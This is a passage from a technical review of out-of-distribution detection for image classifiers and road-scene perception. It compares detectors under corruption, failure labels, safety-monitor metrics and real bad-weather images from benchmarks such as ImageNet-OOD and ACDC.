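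The softmax score averages 60.79% against near classes over all the pictures and 76.02% on the clean ones. By the same arithmetic, it must get about 47% on the 50,000 shifted pictures, slightly worse than guessing. Against far classes it gets about 61% on them. MOS gets about 60% on the shifted pictures against near classes, so it keeps some ability to tell a shifted familiar object from a new one.

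A single AUROC pooled over all 15 corruptions can't show which ones degrade detection. In Viviers and colleagues' results for each corruption, fog and noise often moved a score in opposite directions, which suggests that an average over the 15 may hide failures that cancel each other out.

### What data augmentation changes

Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on deliberately altered pictures. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each picture, RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations, and DeepAugment passes pictures through distorted image-processing networks. The table shows the full-spectrum results for near classes, then far classes.

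| Training | Top softmax probability | SHE | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.79% / 72.32% | 61.21% / 83.04% | 54.35% |
| RandAugment | 61.36% / 72.07% | 64.41% / 76.68% | 55.57% |
| DeepAugment | 63.51% / 75.40% | 68.27% / 78.85% | 57.82% |
| AugMix | 63.14% / 74.62% | 69.66% / 83.06% | 57.46% |

AugMix with SHE had the best near-class result of any combination in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training pictures discourage a network from relying on patterns, such as fine texture, that happen to go with a label, so that a new object with the same pattern produces a weaker response. This would also explain why AugMix added 8 points to SHE but only 2 to the softmax probability.

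The explanation doesn't hold for far classes. AugMix left SHE's result on far classes unchanged, while DeepAugment lowered it by 4 points and RandAugment by 6. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open. A network trained to ignore texture may also ignore some of what makes a far class look different from the training classes.

### Corruption against new classes

*ImageNet-OOD* tests the confusion between appearance and meaning more directly. Its data set, also called ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 pictures from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. They come from the larger collection from which those thousand classes were drawn, so they should look much like the training pictures and differ mainly in content. The data set leaves out classes that overlap with a known one, such as frozen desserts, which include ice cream. It also leaves out look-alikes that even human labellers confuse,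 such as violas and violins.

They then compared these new classes with clean ImageNet pictures and with ImageNet-C, averaging the results over 13 networks. They also set each detector's threshold to catch 75% of the new-class pictures and counted how many correctly classified pictures of known classes it also rejected. Max-logit is the largest raw class score, or logit. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far a picture's features lie along directions in which the training pictures vary little. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score.

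| Detector | AUROC, new classes against clean pictures | AUROC, new classes against corrupted pictures | Correct clean pictures rejected | Correct corrupted pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 18.0% | 53.6% |
| Max-logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 17.8% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 19.3% | 67.4% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 27.1% | 73.5% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 22.2% | 85.3% |
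| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% | 91.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 57.8% | 92.3% |

The last column matters most because it counts only corrupted pictures that the classifier got right. At this threshold, even the best detector rejected more than half of them. ViM was nearly as good as the softmax score on clean pictures (22% rejected against 18%) but rejected 85% of the correctly classified corrupted ones. All seven detectors also tended to score correctly classified pictures from ImageNet-C as more abnormal than pictures of new classes.

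*ImageNet-OOD* concludes that modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and more so than the older softmax score does. The evidence on corruption supports a slightly weaker claim. Four of the seven detectors in the table fell below 50% AUROC, which means they tended to rate corrupted images of familiar objects as more anomalous than images of new objects. The other three stayed just above 50% and barely separated the two. The softmax score kept the highest AUROC but lost 24 points, more than the nearest-neighbour detector, whose AUROC was already low before corruption.

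The evidence for this claim is stronger on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as cartoons. The researchers divided the renditions and the new-class pictures into 100 subsets each, according to how closely they resembled ImageNet as measured by a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. For each group, they fitted a line relating this distance to AUROC. The energy score's line started at 85% to 87% for renditions and at 76% to 78% for new classes, so it detected renditions more easily at similar distances. ViM and ReAct also showed a clear gap, but the softmax score didn't. However, turning a photograph into a cartoon is a very different change from adding fog, and the paper reports no such comparison for ImageNet-C.

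Differences in appearance can also make a detector look better than it is. On OpenImage-O, an older set of pictures of new classes taken from another source, the ASH-B method beat the softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, where the pictures resemble the training set, it was 0.3 points worse than softmax. ViM's 4.3-point lead on OpenImage-O also disappeared. When the researchers looked at individual pictures, they found that ViM tends to flag texture-like images and ASH-B tends to flag images with text, and both kinds are more common in OpenImage-O.

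Their last check used networks with random weights. Because these networks had learned nothing, any detector attached to them should do no better than guessing. On new classes the detectors scored about 50%, as expected. But on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, they tended to rate blurred pictures as abnormal and noisy ones as normal. This fits the idea that blur weakens the signals inside a network and noise strengthens them, whatever the network has learned. Training may add to this bias or counteract it, but some of it seems to come from how networks process pixels.

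### Camera failures and vision-language models

In two recent studies, the ranking of detectors seems to depend heavily on the setting. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than three million nuts, grains, stones, pieces of glass and other small objects as they fell through an industrial sorting machine, always against the same blue background. Their tests include 25 kinds of synthetic image that imitate camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors, such as black frames, stripes, pure noise and pictures with swapped colour channels. Counting these images as out of distribution is hardly controversial, since a black frame has no correct label.

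Krumpl and colleagues set each threshold to accept 99% of the normal pictures, because a sorting plant can't throw away 5% of good food. At these thresholds, the top softmax probability missed 80% of the synthetic images and the energy score missed 69%. Detectors that use features did better. The nearest-neighbour detector missed 35%, the Mahalanobis detector 33% and GRAM only 2%. GRAM checks whether correlations between signals inside the network stay within the range they had in training.

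This order is nearly the reverse of the one in *ImageNet-OOD*, where the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors did worst. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the difference to their uniform pictures. When light and background are constant, the features of each class form tight clusters, and anything odd lies well outside them. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 3.67 in one of their tasks, compared with 1.31 on ImageNet.

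Most of the synthetic images simulate total failures, however, and plant operators would want a detector to tolerate a slightly dim lamp or a dusty lens. Tight clusters might make a distance-based detector less tolerant of these small faults, for the same reason they make it good at catching black frames. Lighting also affects the tests with real objects. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the lighting for food and accepted that glass and other non-food items might be over- or underexposed, as they would be in a real plant. A detector may therefore catch some of the glass because of its glare.

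Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied detectors built on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures to place an image and its matching text close together. The detector compares a picture with one text per known class, such as "a photo of a chair", and with texts for everything else, such as "an unrelated object". A typical score for how normal the picture is divides exp(s) for the best-matching known class by the sum of exp(s) over all the texts, where s is the picture's similarity to a text.

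Lee and colleagues report that performance stays roughly stable when they add noise and common corruptions to the pictures, but changes markedly with the wording of the texts. CLIP's training may explain the stability under corruption. The captioned internet pictures it was trained on presumably include many that are dark, hazy or blurred, and captions rarely mention the blur, so fog may hardly be a shift for CLIP.

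Still, Lee and colleagues say this stability holds for any typical picture, whether or not it shows a known class. If they corrupted both groups, the result could be stable even if the threshold no longer works, as in the last row of the idealised example. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP with corrupted pictures on the normal side only, as part of their large pool. CLIP clearly beat an ImageNet-trained network of the same size on far classes, in both standard and full-spectrum evaluation, but the results on near classes were mixed. DINOv2, a large model trained on pictures without labels, was better than the ImageNet-trained network throughout.

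### Should a foggy picture of a known class raise an alarm?

Researchers disagree about the labels underlying these results. In 2020 Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues counted every covariate-shifted picture as out of distribution. Yang and colleagues object that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a benchmark shouldn't penalise a model for coping with unfamiliar conditions.

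Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should not flag a blurry picture of a dog, because it still shows a dog. They add that a system usually ignores the classifier's answer for a flagged picture, so flagging shifted pictures wastes the classifier's ability to handle them.

Their own figures weaken this argument. If accuracy was 54.35% over the whole normal group and 76.18% on the clean part, the classifier got only about 35% of the shifted pictures right. Full-spectrum evaluation would count an alarm on any of the other 65% as an error, even though the alarm would have stopped a wrong answer. Most of those pictures are artistic renditions, and a stronger classifier would get more of them right. But the labels are the same for every classifier, even though the usefulness of an alarm depends on how good the classifier is. The point about the blurry dog has a similar gap, since a person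 may recognise a dog in fog when the network can't.

Whether a corrupted photograph should count as out-of-distribution therefore depends on what the detector is for. An inspector looking for faulty sensors wants it to flag every corrupted picture, but a researcher collecting examples of new classes does not want it to flag foggy pictures of familiar things.

Someone who needs to detect both changes in appearance and new content could run a separate detector for each. A score built from first-layer statistics, like the one that solved the MNIST test, could detect changes in appearance. Neither detector would show a driver whether the network can still interpret the road correctly, because testing that requires labels for the network's failures.

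## Alarms compared with the model's actual errors

Several studies have scored detectors against failure labels, which record whether the monitored model got each input right.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues argued for failure labels by measuring how much protection a perfect OOD detector would give. They knew which test images they had altered or taken from elsewhere, so they simulated a detector that flags exactly those images and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught. The test covered three sets of small images, two networks and nine kinds of unusual input per set. The nine kinds were three collections of new classes, three corruptions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image deliberately to make the network fail.

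On new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the mistakes, because the classifiers also misclassified some ordinary images. It did worse on corruptions and attacks, where many of its alarms were also for images the classifier had got right.

Guérin and colleagues report that a classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2. At those rates, it would get 63 of 1,000 ordinary images and 196 of their 1,000 brightened copies wrong. A detector that flags every brightened image and nothing else has a perfect AUROC for spotting the change, but it misses 63 of the 259 mistakes, and 804 of its 1,000 alarms are false because the classifier gets those images right. At a factor of 3, where the classifier does much worse, 552 of the 1,000 alarms are still false.

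Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the labels marked OOD inputs or the model's mistakes. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of mistakes, but this didn't show when the detectors were scored against OOD labels. For the other five detectors, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Finding that threshold requires labelled failures, so an engineer who has to set it in advance would probably get worse results.

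Guérin and colleagues argue that a proxy makes sense only when the quantity of interest is hard to measure. Counting a classifier's mistakes is easy, because the test images already have labels. Knowing which images the classifier gets wrong can also help a monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and monitors normally treat such images as examples of safe input. When they removed misclassified images before fitting Outside-the-Box, the share of mistakes it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

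### The same picture under two models

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Averly and Chao apply failure labels to every kind of shift. Under these labels, a detector should reject images the model misclassifies, whether they come from the training distribution or have a covariate shift, and all images of new classes.

Whether a corrupted image should trigger an alarm depends on whether the classifier labels it correctly. If one classifier labels a foggy photograph of a dog as a dog and another labels it as a wolf, only the second needs an alarm. The dispute over whether corrupted images count as normal therefore depends on the classifier, since accepting them all assumes that it labels every one correctly and rejecting them all assumes that it labels every one incorrectly.

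Averly and Chao compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a CLIP model of similar design on four shifted versions of ImageNet. They set the softmax detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and measured how many shifted pictures it flagged.

| Shifted pictures | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: flagged | CLIP: correct | CLIP: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4% | 6.1% | 59.5% | 4.6% |
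| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 24.1% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys) | 36.2% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a classifier misread them) | 0.0% | 18.5% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

On the drawings, renditions and misread photographs, CLIP got more pictures right and its detector flagged fewer of them. Fewer errors should bring fewer alarms, but the alarms fell much more than the errors did. On ImageNet-R, CLIP misclassified 39.4% of the pictures and the detector flagged 7.7%. Even if every flagged picture was an error, the detector missed four-fifths of the errors.

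Averly and Chao also conclude that a more accurate classifier makes it easier to tell its correct predictions on shifted pictures from its mistakes. Their main evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measure separation with an F1 score that counts correctly classified pictures as positives. This score rises with accuracy even if the detector never raises an alarm. A detector that accepted every picture would score 53% at ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R and 75% at CLIP's.

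Comparisons between detectors attached to the same classifier avoid this problem. Averly and Chao tested the softmax score, the largest logit, the energy score, GradNorm and ViM. With every classifier, the softmax score was best at finding ordinary pictures that the classifier got wrong, and it was usually best on shifted pictures too. No method was consistently best on new classes. They find the softmax result unsurprising because training adjusts the softmax output to reduce misclassification. Their shifted sets contain no fog, rain or darkness, so the ranking might differ in those conditions.

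### Which scores catch mistakes on corrupted pictures

*ImageNet-OOD* also runs its tests on clean and corrupted pictures with failure labels. Under these labels, a detector should accept pictures of known classes that the classifier got right and reject the classifier's mistakes on known classes and all pictures of new classes. The table gives AUROC averaged over the same 13 networks as before. Max-cosine is the input's largest cosine similarity to a class.

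| Detector | Known classes clean | Known classes corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 86.9% | 80.8% |
| Max-cosine | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Max-logit | 84.1% | 76.9% |
| Energy | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 82.5% | 70.7% |
| ASH-B | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| ReAct | 65.7% | 60.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 55.0% | 51.9% |

With failure labels, corruption lowered the softmax score's performance by 6 points, compared with 24 points in the test that counted every corrupted picture of a known class as normal. The pictures and scores were the same in both tests, so much of the 24-point drop came from penalising the detector for flagging pictures that the classifier had misread. ViM lost 12 points even with failure labels, so at least part of its drop on corrupted pictures is real.

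In one example, the researchers zoomed in on an ostrich photograph, and the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. ViM and ReAct had both rated the original picture more normal than 99% of the new-class pictures, but they rated the zoomed version more normal than only about 61% of them. The softmax score still placed the zoomed version above 95% of them.

A detector can get better at finding new classes while getting worse at catching the model's mistakes. On clean pictures, max-logit beat the softmax score by 0.7 points at finding new classes but lost by 2.8 points with failure labels. The two ranked the new-class pictures almost identically. Max-logit did better on new classes because it rated misclassified ImageNet pictures as more normal, and those pictures count as normal in a new-class test.

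*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Paul Jaeger and colleagues, 2023) also argued for judging these methods by the failures they catch. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that this paper, Averly and Chao, Guérin and colleagues, and a 2022 paper by Zhu and colleagues all found no gain from recent detectors on this task. That slightly overstates the result of Guérin and colleagues, who found that adding ReAct to the softmax and energy scores helped, most clearly with failure labels. ReAct did badly in the table above, so its value may depend on the networks and images.

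### Photographs under changing light and camera settings

ImageNet-C alters image files after the photo is taken. For ImageNet-ES, the data set in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, researchers changed the lighting and camera settings instead. They showed ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on or off. They also varied the sensor's sensitivity (ISO), the shutter speed and the aperture, which affect the photo's brightness, noise and blur.

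The collection contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 original pictures from 200 classes. Half of the originals form the test set, which uses three values for each camera setting. That gives 27 manual combinations, each used with the lamps on and off, for 54 conditions. The researchers also took five shots of each picture on automatic exposure under each lighting condition.

The researchers attached five detectors to a small classifier, EfficientNet-B0, and used Averly and Chao's failure labels. The softmax score and ODIN, a refinement of it, tracked the classifier's accuracy fairly well across the 54 conditions, better than ASH, ReAct and ViM did. ViM's pattern was the most dangerous, because its scores marked pictures as increasingly normal as accuracy approached zero. The softmax score, ODIN and ReAct consistently had higher F1 scores than ViM and ASH.

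On five datasets of new classes, the order reversed and ViM was best. The researchers suspect that years of work on detecting new classes may have made detectors worse at handling changes in light and camera settings. Their results fit this explanation, but they tested only five detectors and one main classifier.

The table shows accuracy for four classifiers, including large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. The best camera setting is the one that gave the highest accuracy on the test pictures.

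| Classifier | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the best camera setting, EfficientNet-B0 was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. A better photograph can therefore make a harmful shift harmless without changing the classifier or the detector. A controller that had to choose the setting in advance would probably gain less, because the researchers used the test labels to find the best one. The best setting also depends on the light. With the same manual settings, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

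Some pictures taken at the best settings for the network were so bright that people struggled to make out the content, while some taken at the worst settings were easier to read. An engineer therefore can't judge by eye which exposures are harmful to a network.

Photographing a screen leaves out much of what happens outdoors. A screen gives off its own light, so the displayed dog stays bright when the lamps go out, unlike a real dog. Lamps can't cast new shadows across the pictured object or change the highlights on its surface, and the room has no fog or rain. Automatic exposure may also have done unusually badly because the camera was photographing a bright screen in a dark room. The researchers acknowledge that printed photographs or real objects would be more realistic.

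### Counting what an alarm saves and costs

AUROC and F1 don't say how much safer a system becomes or how often it stops for no reason. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Each prediction receives one value for safety and one for progress with the system's task. The measures are averages over a test set:

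- Safety Gain is the safety value with the monitor minus the value without it.
- Residual Hazard is the safety value of a perfect model minus the value with the monitor.
- Availability Cost is the task value without the monitor minus the value with it.

In the simplest version for a classifier, the safety value is 0 for a wrong prediction that the monitor accepts and 1 otherwise. The task value is 0 for a correct prediction that the monitor discards and 1 otherwise.

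Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 foggy frames wrong, and a monitor flags 150 of those mistakes along with 240 of the 800 correct predictions. The monitor reduces the number of wrong answers that get through from 200 to 50, which raises the average safety value from 0.80 to 0.95. The Safety Gain is therefore 0.15 and the Residual Hazard is 0.05, which add up to the classifier's error rate of 0.20. The Availability Cost is 240/1,000, or 0.24. Dividing the Safety Gain by the error rate shows that the monitor catches 75% of mistakes (0.15/0.20), and dividing the Availability Cost by the classifier's accuracy gives a false alarm rate of 30% (0.24/0.80).

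The same 390 alarms get very different results if the labels describe the weather instead of the classifier's mistakes:

| What the monitor should catch | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's mistakes | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Every foggy frame | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0 |
| No foggy frame | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

Counting every foggy frame as a threat makes the 240 discarded correct answers look like a safety benefit, while counting none as a threat makes the 150 caught mistakes look like a drawback.

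Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors on CIFAR-10 images with altered lighting, one using features from the monitored classifier and the other using features from a separate autoencoder. With failure labels, the autoencoder monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.184, a Residual Hazard of 0.140 and an Availability Cost of 0.304. The classifier-based monitor had 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154. These values imply that the autoencoder monitor flagged about 57% of mistakes and 45% of correct predictions. The classifier-based monitor flagged about 23% of each, so at that threshold its alarms did not help distinguish mistakes from correct predictions.

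The effect on the whole system can be worse than frame-by-frame results suggest. Guerin and colleagues tested a car with an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA, where a pedestrian stepped out in front of it from between parked cars. The system used a standard object detector to find pedestrians, and its monitor raised an alarm when the image lost contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly. They ran 53 simulations with twelve image faults, including smoke, rain and sun flare, at varying intensities.

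About 15% of the runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those collisions. Availability fell by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The frame-by-frame results were much better, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065.

A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing spot from images with added fog, blur and other faults. Its monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when the researchers scored each candidate spot separately, but 0.108 when they scored the final choice. By rejecting a safe spot, the monitor could leave the drone without a good place to land.

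### A detector tied to the model's task

Most detectors in these comparisons look for unusual inputs or low confidence and don't measure whether a change in the input affects the model's answer. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build that connection into the score. For an input x and a model output f, such as the probability of the predicted class, they compute

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here ∇f describes how the output changes as each pixel changes, and Δf is the sum of f's second derivatives. The term ∇log p points towards images more typical of the training data. Kozyra and Reinert estimate it with a diffusion model.

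Under mild conditions, this score averages zero over the training distribution p. Over a new distribution q, its average is

−E[∇f · ∇log(q/p)]

where E is the average over q. The second gradient describes the direction in which the data have shifted. If the model's output doesn't respond to changes in that direction, the product is zero and the score ignores the shift, however large it is.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with points on a plane and a small network that learns to predict y = x₂ − x₁. The training points follow a standard normal distribution in each coordinate, and the test points are shifted by 10 units. A shift along (1, 1) increases both coordinates equally, so y stays the same on average and the ideal score is zero. A shift along (1, −1) lowers y by about 14.1, and the ideal score averages 14.1. A likelihood-based detector responds equally to both shifts because the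 distance is the same. In the experiment, the network's error and the TASTE score rose and fell together as the direction changed.

The pattern also held for handwritten digits. Kozyra and Reinert added wide borders to the images so they could shift the digits without cutting them off. Shifting a digit changed neither the accuracy nor the score, while rotating it lowered the accuracy and raised the score. Likelihood-based scores didn't distinguish shifts from rotations.

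Both experiments averaged the score over a whole test set, which is much easier than deciding whether a single camera frame needs an alarm. Kozyra and Reinert note that their guarantees for averages don't ensure reliable detection on individual inputs.

The single-image tests used standard benchmarks, including CIFAR-10-C, where the task was to flag every corrupted image. TASTE's AUROC was 61.9%, compared with 62.6% for the energy score and 61.2% for the softmax score. These results don't show whether TASTE works in bad weather, because the benchmark counts it as an error when a detector ignores a harmless corruption, as TASTE is meant to do. A fair test would label the same images by whether the model misclassified them. TASTE could also miss confident mistakes, because the gradient of the top softmax probability shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 100%, and TASTE's score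 may shrink with it.

TASTE is also slow. On ImageNet it took 122 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 for the softmax score. A camera recording at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame.

### Dangers that the labels don't record

Failure labels describe one model on one test set. Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures give no guarantee for a different model or different conditions. If a manufacturer retrains the network, the earlier results may no longer apply.

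A model can be unsafe even when its answer is correct. Suppose a steering network drives into fog so thick that it can't detect the lane markings, and it outputs "straight ahead". On a straight road this answer is correct, so an alarm counts as false under the failure label, even though the network will fail at the next bend. If the test set contains only straight roads, a detector that raises no alarm in such fog will score better than one that does.

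*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a criterion that would catch this case. Under this criterion, an input is within the model's scope only if the model's internal signals contain the meaningful features its final stage relies on. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks ordinary and the output looks confident. Identifying the right features is difficult, and a mistake there could be as misleading as a poor test set.

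Models that output a number are almost never exactly right, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Dario and colleagues, whose model locates a runway, describe a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. Changing the acceptable error changes which foggy frames count as failures. Failure labels therefore still depend on an arbitrary threshold, although a tolerance in metres is easier to justify than a cut-off for how foggy an image must be to count as out of distribution.

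Supporters of failure labels can answer part of the objection. Engineers can easily rerun a new model on the old images and recompute the labels. Guérin and colleagues also recommend including inputs from outside the training distribution in tests with failure labels, which they say researchers rarely do. Adding foggy bends to the test set would expose the blind steering network.

The reply is weaker for rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 independent foggy frames, its true error rate in such fog could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would make no mistakes on 300 frames about 5% of the time. Consecutive frames from one drive are far from independent, so they are even weaker evidence of a low error rate. An alarm in fog unlike anything in the tests may therefore be useful, even if the model was right on every labelled frame from similar fog.

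## Monitors tested on road images in fog, rain, snow, night and glare

Photographs taken from cars show weather more realistically than altered ImageNet pictures do, but most tests on them don't use labels showing where the perception model failed. A monitor here means an OOD detector that evaluates a whole road image. The tests usually count it as correct whenever it flags a foggy or dark frame, even if the perception model worked correctly on that frame. Judging whether those alarms were warranted also requires knowing how much accuracy object detectors lose in the same weather.

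Researchers often take their normal images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed in daylight and fair weather in about fifty cities, mostly in Germany. For images of real bad weather, many use ACDC, which Christos Sakaridis and colleagues published in 2021. It contains photographs of Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night.

### A monitor built from general-purpose features

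The monitor of Keser and colleagues extracts an image's features with a large pre-trained network and flags the image if those features are rare among the Cityscapes training images. It doesn't need access to the perception model's internals, so a carmaker could use it with a model bought from a supplier that keeps its workings secret.

Keser and colleagues compared features from four families of networks: CLIP, DINOv2, its predecessor DINO, and Grounding DINO, which is trained to locate objects that match a written description. They also compared five ways of modelling the features. The simplest averages the cosine similarity between a new image's feature vector and every training vector, and a faster variant compares the new vector only with the training average. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training features, a Gaussian mixture models them as a sum of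 several bell curves, and a normalizing flow is the most flexible of the five.

The flow works through a series of reversible layers. Each layer splits the feature vector into two parts, x₁ and x₂, keeps x₁ as it is, and replaces x₂ with

x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

where s and t are small neural networks. Suppose two features have nearly equal values on every clear image. A layer with s = 0 and t(x₁) = −x₁ turns the second feature into the difference between the two, which stays close to zero in clear weather. If fog changes the pair from (2, 2) to (2, 0), the difference becomes −2 and the density drops, even though 2 and 0 are both ordinary values on their own. A Gaussian mixture can also learn a straight-line relationship like this one, but a flow can follow curved ones more closely.

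The normalizing flow's flexibility helped with Grounding DINO features. A monitor that fitted a Gaussian mixture to them missed 79% of images in light synthetic fog, 60% in real rain and 24% in real snow, while one that used a flow missed 36%, 35% and 4%.

### Results by condition

The table shows the share of bad-weather images that passed without an alarm when the threshold accepted 95% of the normal images. This is FPR95 under the convention that a false positive is a missed bad-weather image. The monitors in all four columns use a flow.

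| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Denser synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Synthetic drops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| Real fog (ACDC) | 8% | 4% | 35% | 46% |
| Real night (ACDC) | 2% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
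| Real snow (ACDC) | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

Each column shows one of several versions the researchers tested. Grounding DINO is best in four of the eight conditions and ties with DINO on lens drops, but CLIP misses the fewest images in real fog, rain and snow. Rain is the hardest of the real conditions for three of the four networks. A smaller Grounding DINO network missed almost the same share of rainy images, 34%. ACDC's validation set has only about a hundred images per condition, so a difference of one percentage point is about one image.

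Light fog causes misses because it removes little of an object's contrast. In the fog model described earlier, an object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−βd) of its contrast, where β is the fog density. Keser and colleagues label their two densities 0.05 and 0.2. If these correspond to the 0.005 and 0.02 per metre of the published data set, a car 50 metres away keeps 78% of its contrast in the light fog and 37% in the denser fog.

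A car may well drive safely in such light fog, in which case the alarms are errors and the misses are correct decisions. Grounding DINO, which has the best result in the table, would then be the worst monitor to use, with false alarms on 64% of the lightly fogged images, compared with 33% for CLIP and 17% for DINOv2.

DINOv2's features seem to make a poor monitor for both weather and new objects, at least with a flow as the density model. With the flow, DINOv2 missed 46% of the images in Lost and Found, a set of photographs of real obstacles on the road, while Grounding DINO missed 16%. DINOv2's low alarm rate in bad weather therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it ignores weather but notices new objects.

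### Synthetic weather and real weather

The two rows for rain, at 0% and 35%, come from different kinds of images, so the gap is not proof that synthetic rain is too easy. The synthetic images have visible drops on the lens, while ACDC's rain images show falling rain, wet roads and grey skies. Drops on the lens distort the image directly. Rain in the scene mostly changes reflections and light, and the Cityscapes training images already include some overcast days.

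Keser and colleagues conclude that the monitors respond more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. Grounding DINO's results fit this conclusion fairly well, but CLIP's don't. CLIP missed 47% of the images with synthetic lens flare, a disturbance at the camera, but only 3% of those with real snow in the scene. The strength of a disturbance probably matters as much as its origin, since snow covers large parts of the image while flare can leave most of it unchanged.

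Synthetic images aren't consistently easier or harder to detect than real ones. CLIP missed 67% of images in light synthetic fog, 21% in denser synthetic fog and 4% in real fog, so a test on only the light fog would badly underestimate it. Testing Grounding DINO only on lens drops would greatly overestimate how well it works in ordinary rain.

Real photographs usually differ from the normal images in more than the weather. ACDC was recorded in a different country from most of Cityscapes and with a different camera, so a monitor could flag a snowy ACDC image partly because of the place or the camera. In an earlier version of their paper, Keser and colleagues guard against this by adding ACDC's clear-weather images to the normal data, both when fitting the monitor and when testing it. The later version has identical figures for ACDC but doesn't mention this step. If they kept it, the high detection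 rates in snow and fog are much more likely to reflect the weather itself.

### Scores taken from the perception model

The study also tested seven established detectors attached to DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. Keser and colleagues trained such networks on Cityscapes and used the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of normal images.

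GradNorm, the gradient-based score, missed 6% of the images in dense synthetic fog and none of those with lens drops, while the other six detectors missed between 80% and 99% in both conditions. The energy score flagged about 1% of foggy images, compared with 5% of clear ones.

GradNorm detected dense fog but missed 94% of images with artificial objects pasted into the street, and its AUROC on them was 45%. A car that relied on it would usually get no warning of a strange object. Keser and colleagues suggest that distortions of the whole image affect the gradients more strongly than a single inserted object does. Methods that look for unknown objects pixel by pixel address this problem directly.

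The comparison also shows that a monitor's sensitivity to fog depends heavily on how its features were trained. With a ResNet-50 network and a flow, ImageNet features missed 25% of the images in dense fog, while CLIP features missed 53%. This fits the earlier suggestion that CLIP's features are less sensitive to haze because its training pictures included it. With a Swin-B network, ImageNet features did worse, missing 35% of the foggy images, while Grounding DINO's features missed none. Training on more varied data therefore doesn't by itself make a monitor more or less sensitive to weather.

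### Does rejecting flagged images help?

Keser and colleagues made one direct test of whether their monitor, Grounding DINO with a flow, finds images that the perception model handles badly. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset, which has different vehicles, objects and surroundings. The monitor ranked the images by similarity to Cityscapes, and they kept only the most similar 75%, 50% or 25%.

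The measure was mean intersection over union. It divides the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to a class by the number that belong to that class in either the prediction or the true labels, then averages this ratio over classes.

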